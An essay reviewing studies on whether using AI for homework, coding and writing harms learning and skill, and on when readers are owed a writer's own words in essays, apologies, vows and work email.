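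Another explanation is that some students lost interest in school and started using AI at about the same time. Strömberg and colleagues doubt this, because similar falls were extremely rare among students who weren't using AI. Losses were also larger among heavier users, at about 5% for students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week and 30% for those who reported five hours or more. But students had to remember when they had started, and heavy users may differ from light users in other ways. The study makes a strong case that outsourcing homework harms learning, but the exact size of the harm is less certain.

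Data from ALEKS, a commercial mathematics platform, support the same conclusion. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they must solve by moving things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% among college students, 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students. It didn't change detectably among fifth-graders, who probably have less freedom to use AI.

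On college placement tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly, again relative to graph problems, fell by 25% when the tests were supervised and rose by 85% when they weren't. It's hard to explain both changes without AI. However, the researchers couldn't see who used AI, and the study times and test results came from different groups of students. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns the platform, although the findings don't reflect well on it.

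If students used to get 80% of the problems right, a 25% fall in the odds would bring them down to 75%. FutureEd reports a much bigger drop, from about 80% to 60%, which doesn't match the study's main estimate. The true fall in the odds could plausibly be anything from 2% to 44%.

### Learning and deskilling at work

Students are supposed to be practising, but most employees have to produce something. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a code library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone was told to work as fast as they could, with a limit of 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI on how the library worked.

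The AI group did 17% worse on the quiz, a difference of 0.74 SD, and wasn't significantly faster. Some participants spent more than 30% of their time writing questions to the assistant. With only 26 people in each group, the true effect on learning could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, so experience doesn't seem to remove the need for practice when a tool is new.

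The researchers watched everyone's screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Those who had AI do the whole task finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Those who repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Those who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Those who had AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result scored highest, at 86%. Their approach is close to Miessler's weekly quiz. Only a handful of people followed each pattern, and they chose it themselves, so these are ideas to try, not established methods.

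The debugging results still matter to Lambda's argument. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into errors and had to resolve them. Programmers who give every error to AI may lose the part of the job they learn most from.

Some evidence from law points the other way. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz discusses a randomized trial in which students used AI to pull together legal materials, apply rules and revise their analysis. Those who used it early in the process did better later, even without it. This may be because legal training teaches people to ask follow-up questions, so the students questioned the AI's work instead of copying it.

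Generative AI may also affect senior and junior professionals differently, because juniors still have most of their skills to learn. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, a trial that Autor registered in 2025, was designed to test whether a tool for drafting and criticising patent claims, together with training in how to use it, changes how fast and how much lawyers with different levels of expertise learn, as well as the quality and speed of their work. Because the trial combines the tool with training, any benefit could come from the training as much as from the tool.

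None of these studies shows deskilling in the strict sense, since people who never learn Trio properly have no skill to lose. The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28% of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22% of the patients they examined without AI.

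Critics pointed out that the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients examined without AI may also have differed from the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues rightly cite the study as correlational evidence. The software marked places on a video image and wasn't generative AI, so we can infer little from the result about what happens to a doctor who discusses diagnoses with a chatbot.

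### Short trials and long comparisons

Most of the randomized trials, which can best show cause and effect, were very short, and the studies that covered months or years didn't assign AI use at random.

| Study | AI tested | When people worked without it | Did chance decide who had AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4 | Within the same 90-minute session | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5 | Immediately, in a session of about 15 minutes | Yes |
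| Shen and Tamkin | GPT-4o | Straight after the tasks | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o and o1-preview | At the next midterm exam | Yes, for early access to the course's tools |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Doubao, DeepSeek and others | Monthly, and in entrance exams up to two years or more later | No |
| Rismanchian and colleagues | Whatever students used | In tests over nearly three years | No |
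| Budzyń and colleagues | Software that marks growths | In the three months after AI arrived | No |

The trials were too short to show whether a loss lasts. Someone who copies answers for ten minutes may catch up after another ten minutes of practice. The Chinese study suggests that losses build up when the copying continues, as the gym comparison would suggest. Together, the trials and the Chinese study give students good reason to do practice tasks without asking AI for the answers. The evidence is weaker for experienced workers who want to keep an old skill, because only the colonoscopy study examined that directly.

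All the tools in these studies are also weaker than the best models of late 2026. That is only a limited reason to dismiss the findings, because the harm came more from people skipping the work than from wrong answers, and a model that can finish the whole assignment leaves them even less to do. A better model could also teach better, but only if someone asks it to teach. Strömberg and colleagues found that the loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, while the tools were improving, perhaps because students or teachers were adapting.

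## Decide whether readers are owed your own words

A professional speechwriter won't learn much from writing a toast to give at her brother's wedding, but he might feel cheated if he found out that AI wrote it. So a writer deciding whether to use AI has to think about the people who will read or hear the text, as well as what she would learn from writing it.

### Where writers draw the line

Willison (2026) writes any text that expresses opinions or uses "I" himself. He lets AI update the documentation for his software, but he removes sentences like "This is designed to help make code easier to maintain", because AI has invented the reason. He also has AI proofread his blog.

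The machine-learning engineer Vicki Boykis, in *My Blog AI Policy*, says she writes all her posts herself and uses AI for little more than small rewordings and tag suggestions. She prefers to struggle with a subject until it's clear to her, and she assumes people who come to her blog want to read her. The Thing of Things blogger is strict about reading as well as writing, and reads every paper AI finds for a literature review. The blogger also promises to read all the code if AI ever analyses data for a post, but a friend who comments on drafts doubts this promise can be kept, because AI writes too much code for anyone to check.

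Another blogger who answered Dynomight's call to publish such limits writes nearly every sentence but lets AI influence the content. The blogger accepts a point from AI only if it would still seem compelling after its exact wording was forgotten. In a personal essay written entirely by the blogger, AI questioned a line claiming that a change in the blogger's life had involved no loss. The blogger realised that the line covered up some sadness and rewrote it to be more honest.

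VandeHei goes much further. He has given his AI tools all his Axios columns and four books to teach them his style. He worked out one column by talking to Claude on walks while training to climb Kilimanjaro, and Claude wrote the draft. His wife, who is more sceptical, warned him not to confuse writing that conveys information with "soul writing", which many people need in order to understand the world.

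In his Harvard class policy, *Should You Use AI to Write for You?*, the political scientist Gary King tells students to produce the best work they can and to use AI if it helps. He adds that AI's first draft is usually inadequate and that others will judge students by whatever they put their name on. This rule suits a published article better than a class exercise, which students do mainly for practice.

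In *Choosing to Stay Human* (One Useful Thing, May 2026), Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school objects to using AI by default, without thinking. He has AI check everything he writes, and sees no reason in principle why a polished email must come from a human mind. But he took decades to develop his own style, with the help of good teachers and rude online comments, and thinks he would have missed out on it if AI had been there to write for him.

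Some of these differences come from what people write. A reader of software documentation wants to get the program working and probably doesn't care who wrote the sentences. But Willison and VandeHei do disagree, because VandeHei's columns are full of opinions and "I".

### Four arguments for writing it yourself

Boykis's main reason is that writing is thinking, much as Schneier says of his students' memos. The essayist Paul Graham says half the ideas in an essay come to him while writing it. Someone who has AI turn a list of points into finished prose may miss those ideas, and the fluent sentences may hide any gaps in the list.

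So far this argument is about the writer's own good. It gives the writer a duty to readers only if they rely on the writer to have thought the matter through, as they do with an essay but not with a parking reminder. It also depends on how a person thinks, since some people think better by talking. Most people who make the argument are keen writers, and Mollick accepts that writing may not be thinking for everyone.

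Willison's rule suggests an argument about vouching. Readers take a sentence such as "I think the new policy will fail" to mean that the person who signed it believes it. If AI drafts the sentence, it has only the information that person supplied and fills in the rest with something plausible. Unless the person checks the draft, they may vouch for a belief they don't hold.

But someone who reads an AI-drafted opinion, agrees with it and signs it hasn't lied, so the argument strictly only requires people to check such sentences. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies that agreeing with a sentence takes much less thought than producing one, so people accept wording that only roughly matches their view. He's probably right, which makes Willison's rule a sensible personal limit. Writing your own opinions may be easier than catching every place where a draft has slightly changed them.

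The argument from effort is mainly about personal messages. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) illustrate it with an apology in *Undermining Mental Proof*. The injured person can't see whether the offender understands what went wrong or cares enough not to do it again. A good apology is evidence of both, because the offender has to understand the harm to describe it accurately, and that takes effort someone who didn't care probably wouldn't make. An apology fails if it looks effortless or gets the offence wrong. If AI can write a detailed apology from a one-line request, the apology no longer proves much about the sender.

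This also hurts people who write their own apologies, because recipients who suspect AI may discount theirs too. But there are other ways to show effort, such as apologising in person or paying for the damage. The argument applies less well to a wedding speech. Wojtowicz and DeDeo think such proofs matter most between people who have little reason to trust each other. A couple usually trust the friend they asked to speak, so the effort of writing the speech is more a gift than evidence.

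The last argument is that unlabelled AI text can save the writer time by leaving readers to do the checking. Readers have learned to treat well-made sentences as a sign that somebody took trouble over them, so they read them attentively. AI can produce such sentences when nobody has taken any trouble, and readers then have to work out for themselves whether the text means anything and whether it's true. Mollick calls posts like this "meaning-shaped attention vampires". A researcher who asked Claude Fable 5 for a short paragraph on the smuggling of AI chips, a subject they knew well, objected to eight phrases as vague or misleading, and thought a newcomer would have missed most of the problems. A writer can avoid this objection by checking the text thoroughly or by saying that AI wrote it.

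The arguments have different consequences for different texts:

| Text | Writing as thinking | Vouching | Effort | Checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essay | Draft it yourself if you're still working out the argument | Opinions and experiences must be yours | Matters little if the argument is good | Check every claim or label the text |
| Manual | AI can draft it once you know how the product works | Remove invented reasons | Doesn't matter | Try out every instruction |
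| Work email | Write it yourself if you haven't decided what you want | Make sure you mean any promise or opinion | Matters for praise and sympathy, not for reminders | Cut whatever the reader doesn't need |
| Apology | Work out what you did wrong before asking for help | You must actually regret it | Write it yourself | Make sure the account of what happened is right |
| Wedding speech | Choose the memories yourself | The stories and feelings must be real | Write it yourself, though help with the order is fine | Check names and dates |

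Work email is the hardest case because one person may send a reminder and a condolence message within ten minutes. According to PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*, people in one study considered AI less suitable for praise or support than for factual updates and routine reminders. But business email can cause offence too. In May 2026 Willison posted a complaint from someone who gets many emails from company founders. The person wrote that an email written by AI and signed by a human "feels like being lied to", and that they had never knowingly finished one.

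### Does the ghostwriter comparison hold?

Few people mind that politicians have speechwriters and celebrities have ghostwriters, so it may seem inconsistent to object when AI writes someone's words.

Givi, Kirk and Hass (2026), in *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous*, tested a version of this comparison in five experiments. Hundreds of people imagined having AI write birthday cards, love letters and other emotional messages to people close to them, and felt guiltier about this than about writing the messages themselves. They felt just as guilty when a friend secretly wrote the message, but not at all guilty about sending a card with a printed verse. The guilt was weaker when the recipient was an acquaintance.

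The comparison with human ghostwriters holds, but it doesn't excuse secret use of AI, as its defenders want it to, because a secret human ghostwriter seems no better. A minister's speechwriter is acceptable because the audience knows that ministers have speechwriters and takes the speech as a statement of the government's position. A bride doesn't expect the groom to have a speechwriter for his vows, which are supposed to be about what he feels.

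One difference between a human ghostwriter and a chatbot is that the ghostwriter usually takes more time and money. A groom who spends two evenings telling a hired writer stories about the bride has at least shown that he'll give up that time and some money. He could spend as long with a chatbot, but he could also finish in 30 seconds, and the bride couldn't tell which he had done.

In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) see another difference in that people can effectively identify ghostwriting but generally can't identify AI text. That seems to overstate how easy ghostwriting is to spot, since a discreet ghostwriter is hard to catch too. More importantly, almost everyone can now have a ghostwriter for everyday messages, which hardly anyone had before.

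Managers seem to treat help from AI differently from help from a person. In four studies with plans registered in advance, Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues (2027) found leaders reluctant to let AI handle their communication with employees, mainly because they felt their role required them to show care. The reluctance didn't extend to delegating communication in general. Perhaps a message from a human assistant still shows that somebody in the office was thinking about the employee.

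The comparison with editors works better for AI proofreading than for AI drafting, because an editor improves a text that the writer has already supplied. A commenter on Thing of Things's policy argued that having AI generate a text isn't using a tool, just as ordering a burger at McDonald's isn't using McDonald's the way a cook uses a stove. This is a good point about who deserves the credit, but giving readers an AI-generated text doesn't wrong them unless the writer lets them think he wrote it.

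Customs can change, and AI drafting would deceive nobody if everyone expected it, just as people expect a printed card to contain someone else's words. People in some offices may already be close to expecting it in routine work email, but they are probably a long way from expecting it in vows and condolences.

### Writers who need help, and writers who dictate

People who write well can easily follow a ban on AI-written text. Mollick points out that AI can help those who struggle with communication to get their ideas across. They may include people writing in a second language, people with dyslexia and people who freeze when they have to write about feelings. If they can't use AI to help write an apology, they may not apologize at all.

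The arguments about vouching and checking allow this kind of help as long as the person can tell whether the text says what they mean. That may be difficult in a language they read badly, but they could ask AI to translate the draft back. The argument from effort is harder to satisfy. But Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite an experiment by Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher in which apologies seemed no less authentic if the sender had used AI only lightly, for example to correct spelling or grammar. So a person can write a clumsy apology and have AI fix the errors without making it much less convincing.

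People can also ask AI what to say and then write the message themselves. For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30 who had asked AI for advice on communication. Many asked it about difficult situations in close relationships, because friends tended to take their side automatically. One interviewee said her female friends would just conclude that "the guy's just not good". Some said that the advice calmed them down or helped them see the other person's view. Wan and Hwang conclude that people often see this kind of use as a sign of care. However, they interviewed the people who sought the advice, not the partners and friends who received the messages, and it's natural to see one's own behaviour as caring.

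Dictation is a stronger challenge to the strict view. Someone who tells AI in detail what they think, and why, has arguably done the thinking and left AI only the phrasing. Users often feel this way too. Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Lennart Ante's interviews with 45 people on dating apps. The 23 who had used AI to write their own messages felt more authentic for it.

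*Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) suggests that the kind of AI help affects how much writers feel a message reflects their own thoughts. It compared people who wrote counterspeech, or replies to hateful posts, alone with people who wrote it in three different ways with AI. Only those who used AI without guidance gave their messages lower ratings for reflecting their genuine thoughts than those who wrote alone. Guided writers gave slightly higher ratings than those who used AI without guidance, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

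Writers can judge how much of an AI-assisted text is their own by comparing how much they put in with how much came out. Someone who dictates 400 words and gets back a tidy 300 has left AI little room to add anything, but if they supply five bullet points and get back 1,000 words, they are putting their name to a great deal they never said. This comparison is more useful than asking whether the text feels like theirs, because people can read a fluent argument and come to believe they had it in mind all along. They could also check by closing the draft and explaining the argument aloud to a friend.

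### How people judge AI-written personal messages

Scott Claessens and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments on this question, six preregistered studies with 3,935 British participants. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises the results. People often thought less of someone who had AI do a task, especially writing love letters, apologies or wedding vows. They were much less critical of using AI to write code or plan a schedule. For personal messages, participants saw the AI user as lazier and as less caring, authentic and trustworthy, even if the person finished the task themselves, had good reasons for using AI and was honest about it.

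*A Costly Co-Pilot?* reports similar results from four studies with 1,219 people in three countries. Participants judged the moral character of people who used AI for a task much more harshly than that of people who did it unaided. The paper's explanation is that AI users seem to make less effort.

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at why in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*. They gave 280 people a short message from "John", an imaginary friend who helped organise neighbourhood events. John thanked them, apologised, bragged or blamed them. Half the participants also saw a label saying that AI had helped with parts of the message. ChatGPT had written all the messages, so differences in wording can't explain the results. Participants rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

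| Message | Average warmth without a label | Average warmth with an AI label | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.3 SD |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.9 SD |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.2 SD |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.1 SD |

Both falls are large. The small rises for brags and blame could easily be due to chance, because each group had only about 35 people. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label makes a message weaker evidence of the sender's character, and that people don't treat the label itself as evidence of bad character. If people simply disliked AI users, the label should have made John seem colder whatever he wrote.

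Their participants' explanations support this. When asked why John had used AI, they most often guessed that he needed help finding the right words (73 of 145 reasons). They mentioned laziness 11 times and a lack of regard for the recipient only nine times. Claessens's participants were less charitable, perhaps because people expect more of a love letter than of a text message about a neighbourhood event, or because John had used AI for only part of his message.

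Everyday messages rarely carry an AI label. Zhu and Molnar tested what difference this makes by having 647 Americans each read an email from "Alex". The email was a thank-you from a close friend, an application to be a nanny, a cover letter for another job or feedback on a project. Participants who were told that AI had written the whole email and Alex hadn't edited it rated Alex 1.7 SD lower than those who were told that Alex had written it alone, a bigger gap than for John's apology. But participants who were told nothing about AI rated Alex as highly as those who were told that Alex was the author.

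A fourth group heard that either Alex or AI could have written the email. Their ratings were 0.4 SD below those for a human author, about a fifth of the gap between the human and AI ratings. Zhu and Molnar calculate that these readers behaved as if there was a 19% chance that AI had written the email. They consider this naive, because 46% of the participants had used AI for a message in the previous two weeks. But someone who used AI for one message in that time may have written dozens of others alone, and many users probably only had AI edit their words. For a randomly chosen email in November 2024, 19% may even have been too high.

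### What these judgments can and can't settle

The experiments are good evidence of what recipients expect, and those expectations matter morally because people can foresee the hurt they will cause by disappointing them. In *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, Collins mentions a newlywed who wrote on Reddit that she was deeply hurt to discover her partner had used ChatGPT for his vows. Someone who knows his partner would feel this way has a good reason to write his own vows.

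But people can also be wrong to think less of someone for using AI. A man with dyslexia who used AI to help write a love letter might have worked on it longer than most people work on theirs, yet Claessens's results suggest that explaining this wouldn't fully restore his reputation. In that case, the recipient seems to be judging him unfairly.

Reputation is also a poor guide to right and wrong because it depends on whether you get caught. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, Alex's reputation didn't suffer when readers didn't know about the AI. Someone who cared only about reputation would therefore use AI and hide it, the behaviour that made Givi and colleagues' participants feel guilty.

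People may also judge others by a standard they don't apply to themselves. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports two studies led by Zoe Purcell, with 477 British and 765 American adults. The Americans put the likelihood that other people would use AI communication tools at 71 out of 100, and their own likelihood at 40. The researchers collected the data in 2021 and 2022, before most people had tried a chatbot. People who knew more about the tools found them more acceptable, so attitudes may have softened since.

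Nearly all these participants judged imaginary senders from a single message. A sister who has known the speaker for 30 years has far better evidence of whether he cares than who drafted his toast, and she might find his use of AI funny. Someone writing to one person, unlike an essayist, can often ask what the reader expects. If that reader is happy with AI's help, probably no one has been wronged.

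## Decide how AI may help while you are learning

Someone who wants to learn from a task can still use AI for part of it. Four personal limits are common: trying the task alone first, asking for explanations instead of answers, asking only for hints, and rewriting the answer from memory afterwards. Research on learning offers a reason for each, but researchers have tested some much more directly with AI than others.

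### The reasons behind the rules

*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a theory called ICAP, which ranks ways of studying by how much the learner does. From lowest to highest, the levels are passive (reading an answer), active (choosing or rearranging material), constructive (producing something new from it, such as an explanation in your own words) and interactive (building on ideas with a partner). The theory predicts that people learn more at each level. A student who pastes in a question and copies the reply stays at the lowest level, and all four rules are meant to move them up.

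Trying first shows learners what they don't understand, so they can ask about it and will probably pay attention to the reply. But it takes time, and a complete beginner may not know enough to make a useful attempt.

An explanation can help learners with later problems, which an answer alone seldom does. But they can read explanations passively too, and can easily think they understand the material because the explanation is fluent. *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of earlier studies in which students understood more when they explained material to themselves. That suggests learners should ask AI for an explanation and then try to explain the material to themselves.

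A rule of asking AI only for hints leaves the learner to take the next step. It is easy to get around, because someone who asks for six hints in a row may end up with the whole solution.

Rewriting from memory is based on the finding that recalling something strengthens the memory of it. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a passage and then either read it again or write down what they remembered. The rereaders remembered slightly more after five minutes, but after a week they remembered 42% of the passage, while the students who had written down what they remembered recalled 56%. Someone who rereads a chatbot's answer may therefore feel well prepared and still forget most of it.

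### Free access to ChatGPT

Students don't always learn less when they can use AI as they like. Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports a spring 2025 experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, an American liberal arts college. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. The researchers randomly chose which of two computer rooms allowed AI in each time slot. Everyone then took a short test without AI. A week later they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without AI and without advance notice.

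Students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD (about 7 percentage points) higher on the first test and 0.21 SD (about 4 percentage points) higher a week later. Their second essays were 0.24 SD better. These results measure the effect of being allowed to use AI rather than of using it, since only about 70% of the students with permission did so.

Both test results are somewhat uncertain. Some students, more of them in the AI group, broke the rules by looking things up during the first test. Without those who admitted it, the gain falls to 0.15 SD. On the second test, a week later, nobody reported cheating and the proctors saw none, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one found about 7% of the time.

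Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching, which may explain why they learned more. They also enjoyed the work more. But they had little to gain by finishing early, and most students in both groups used the full 35 minutes. People doing homework usually want to finish. In Strömberg and colleagues' study, the Chinese pupils whose exam scores fell had also cut their homework time.

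The same difference may explain the poor results in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with 55 students. On one task, students with AI worked for 5.9 minutes on average and those without it for 11.4. Straight after the session, 85% of the group without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, against 48% of the AI group. Two days later, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, against 4% of the others. On the main measure of retention, the AI group was already behind at the end of the session and didn't fall further behind, so they seem to have learned less rather than forgotten faster. If so, the best time to rewrite something from memory is right after the chat, while you can still go back and fill the gaps.

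### What students did with it

A research assistant read the Middlebury students' ChatGPT conversations and sorted the students by whether they had used it to help them work, for example by explaining ideas, or to do the work for them. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations (SD), between each group and the students who weren't allowed to use AI.

| Use of ChatGPT | Students | First essay (with AI) | Second essay (without AI) | First test | Second test |
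| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations and feedback | 46 | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.34 | +0.24 |
| Both | 20 | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.58 | +0.28 |
| Doing the work | 7 | +1.50 | −0.14 | +0.29 | −0.24 |

The students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in by far the best first essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. Those who asked for explanations handed in ordinary first essays but seemed slightly ahead on the second test.

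This fits the advice to ask for explanations but doesn't show that the advice works, because the students chose how to use ChatGPT, as students did in Liu and colleagues' study. The bottom row describes only seven people, who knew more at the start than the explanation group. The sorting also depends on judgment. When Contractor and Reyes had an AI model sort the same conversations, it put 18 students in the bottom group.

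The 20 students who did both had the best average score on each test, even though they let ChatGPT do some of the writing. This slightly weakens the case for a strict rule, though with so few students, the result on the later test could easily be luck.

### Trials that changed how people used AI

Some trials have randomly assigned the kind of AI help participants receive. Bastani and colleagues did this with their two versions of GPT-4, and Contractor and Reyes found five more trials that did it in other ways.

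*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two trials in an econometrics course at a Chilean university. Gallegos built a version of ChatGPT based on ten semesters of course materials and made it available to all the students. Before the midterm exam, a randomly chosen third of them got three emails encouraging them to use it. A larger share of this group used it than of the other students, but the two groups' marks were almost the same.

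Before the final exam, a new random half of the students got three emails about how to use it. Each contained a prompt to copy and paste:

- The first told the chatbot to act as a tutor and withhold the final answer. It had to ask three questions to find out what the student knew, guide them one step at a time while they supplied the next step, and finish with a similar exercise for them to do alone.
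- The second asked for five exam-style questions without solutions. The student would answer them one by one, and the chatbot would correct each answer, briefly explain any mistake and set a similar question.
- The third had the chatbot solve a problem and then check its own solution, naming two mistakes students often make and any part that might be wrong.

The emails raised final exam scores by 0.22 SD among the 289 students in the analysis, and the pass rate rose from 65% to about 78%. Where Gallegos could separate open questions from multiple choice, the gain came from the open questions, with almost none on multiple choice. The true effect could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 0.4 SD. The effect of seeing the advice may also be larger than the study found, because a third of the students who weren't supposed to get the emails saw the advice anyway.

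This is the closest of these trials to a personal limit, since the students were free to ignore the emails and nobody checked. But students may have taken the emails as a hint about what to revise, which could also explain the result. The emails came from the course's coordinators in the last two days before the exam, and the prompts named particular topics, including probit and logit models. That list could have helped students even though, as Gallegos says, the emails added no new course content. A control group that got the topics without the prompts would have settled this.

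Hou and colleagues gave more detailed instructions. Their 95 American undergraduates, who were new to construction management, first studied the same slides. One group then reviewed the slides, another used a course chatbot freely, and a third had to ask the chatbot to do five things for each topic: explain it in two or three sentences, list its most important points, give a real example, compare it with something students often confuse it with, and correct the most important misconception about it.

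On open questions, the slides group averaged 9.7 points out of 18, the free users 10.5 and the guided users 12.4. Multiple-choice scores didn't clearly differ. Over the whole test, guided users scored 0.78 SD higher than free users, a surprisingly large effect for five stock questions. That figure is probably too high, because Hou and colleagues tested everyone straight afterwards and excluded 24 of the 119 participants for missing answers.

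They explain the result with generative learning theory, which holds that people learn by selecting, organising and connecting ideas themselves. The theory fits these prompts poorly, because the chatbot picked out the key points and found the examples. The students may simply have covered more material, and studying comparisons and misconceptions is good preparation for questions that ask for an explanation.

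*Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, an English trial by Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, compared using a chatbot with taking notes. According to Schools Week's *Note taking is still king but can AI help kids understand context*, more than 400 secondary pupils studied two short history passages. They used only a chatbot for one and took notes on the other, with or without the chatbot. Three days later, they remembered and understood more of the passage on which they had taken notes, whether or not they had also used the chatbot. Contractor and Reyes calculate that adding notes to chatbot use improved results by 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations. The Doctor Will See You Now reports that the pupils enjoyed using the chatbot to explore related topics, so taking notes while using it may be a good compromise.

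### Trials where guidance made no difference

*Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026) compared students who could only browse the web, students with AI, and students with AI and guidance. Contractor and Reyes give the details. The 572 students, at the University of Nottingham, had a 15-minute lesson in the invented language Esperanto and about 20 minutes of practice questions. The guidance was a short text about using ChatGPT to learn. Students who read it pasted fewer questions into ChatGPT, as intended, but they scored 0.12 standard deviations below the browsing group in the exam, while those with unrestricted ChatGPT scored 0.04 above it. Chance could explain both differences. But with about 190 people in each group, the study should have detected a benefit as large as that of Gallegos's guidance.

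Changing the tool instead of the instructions didn't improve learning in a trial by Bassner and colleagues (2026), which Contractor and Reyes also describe. Programming students at the Technical University of Munich did a 90-minute Java exercise with ordinary ChatGPT, with an AI tutor called Iris that was designed to guide them, or with no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but when the 275 students in the analysis took a test without AI, all three groups had learned about the same amount.

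Xiao and colleagues tried teaching students to write their own prompts for learning. They randomly assigned all 1,024 students in an introductory programming course in Toronto to one of four short lessons, and analysed the 431 who completed every stage. One group read a two-sentence reminder to treat AI as a tutor. Another read examples of good prompts, and a third built prompts from ready-made options. The last group also wrote each part themselves and got automatic feedback. A good prompt included a role for the AI, what the student already knew, the problem, where they were stuck, what the AI should hold back and how it should teach.

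Six weeks later, in a test on paper without AI, the students still wrote better prompts than before. The improvement ranged from 8 percentage points for those who had read the reminder to 51 for those who had practised writing. But the four groups did equally well in the final exam. Since every group had some instruction, the trial can't show whether instruction is better than none. It does show that large differences in prompt-writing skill needn't lead to different marks. The students could write good prompts when asked, but they may not have done so when rushing to finish an assignment.

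### What separates the successes from the failures

| Trial | Guidance or tool | Time between study and test | Result without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallegos | Three prompts to paste | Up to two days | 0.22 SD better than without the emails |
| Hou and colleagues | Five set requests per topic | None | 0.78 SD better than free use |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | Taking notes while using AI | Three days | 0.13–0.14 SD better than AI alone |
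| Franco and colleagues | Short general advice | None | No gain |
| Bassner and colleagues | A tutor designed to guide students | None | No gain |
| Xiao and colleagues | Four lessons on writing prompts | About six weeks | No difference between lessons |

High stakes don't explain the pattern. Gallegos's students had to pass the course to continue to the master's stage of their degree, which gave them a good reason to follow the advice. But the Toronto students were also taking a real final exam, and the biggest effect came from Hou and colleagues' experiment, in which students had no grade at stake.

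A chatbot built on course materials isn't enough either. Gallegos's students had the same chatbot before the midterm, when encouraging them to use it had no effect on their marks. In Hou and colleagues' study, students who used the chatbot freely did little better than those who only had slides.

Duration might matter more. The advice may have faded before students were tested, which was at most two days later in Chile and about six weeks later in Toronto. But Franco and colleagues tested their students in the same session and still found no benefit. Longer programmes can work when a teacher keeps them going. In Sierra Leone, Google's LearnLM team had maths classes use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half their weekly lessons for eight weeks, and those classes finished 0.26 SD ahead of classes without it. That trial compared AI with no AI, so the gain can't be credited to the feature's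 way of teaching.

The most plausible difference is how specific the guidance was. In the three trials where it helped, students knew exactly what to type or what to do with their hands. Franco and colleagues' students had to turn general advice into action themselves, and they seem to have followed only the advice not to paste in questions. That doesn't teach anyone Esperanto unless they do something useful instead. The Toronto students learned what a good prompt looks like, but nobody gave them one to use before the exam.

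That explanation comes from comparing six trials after the fact, and the trials differ in almost everything else, including the subject and the students' ages. It would be worth testing directly by giving one group general advice and another group the same advice as prompts to paste into the AI.

How much a learner already knows may matter too. Contractor and Reyes cite the results of a trial with patent lawyers that Autor registered in 2025. Senior lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant later did better work on their own, but junior lawyers didn't. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to question the drafts. A beginner may therefore need stricter limits than an expert learning something close to their own field.

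### Should you try first?

There is little direct evidence for the common advice to try a task yourself before using AI. The best test is a trial by Fischer and colleagues (2025), summarised by Contractor and Reyes, in which 334 university students in Berlin studied two extracts from an economics textbook. Some had an AI tutor throughout, some got it only after reading alone for ten minutes, and some never had it. In an exam without AI, students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who never had it. Those who had to wait scored 0.13 standard deviations higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

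The group that worked alone first did worse, if anything. This doesn't refute the rule, because the difference between the two AI groups is small enough to be luck, and the students who waited also had less time with the tutor. More importantly, reading a textbook isn't the same as attempting a problem. Someone who gets stuck on a problem at least knows it, but a reader may misunderstand the second paragraph without noticing and waste the next eight minutes.

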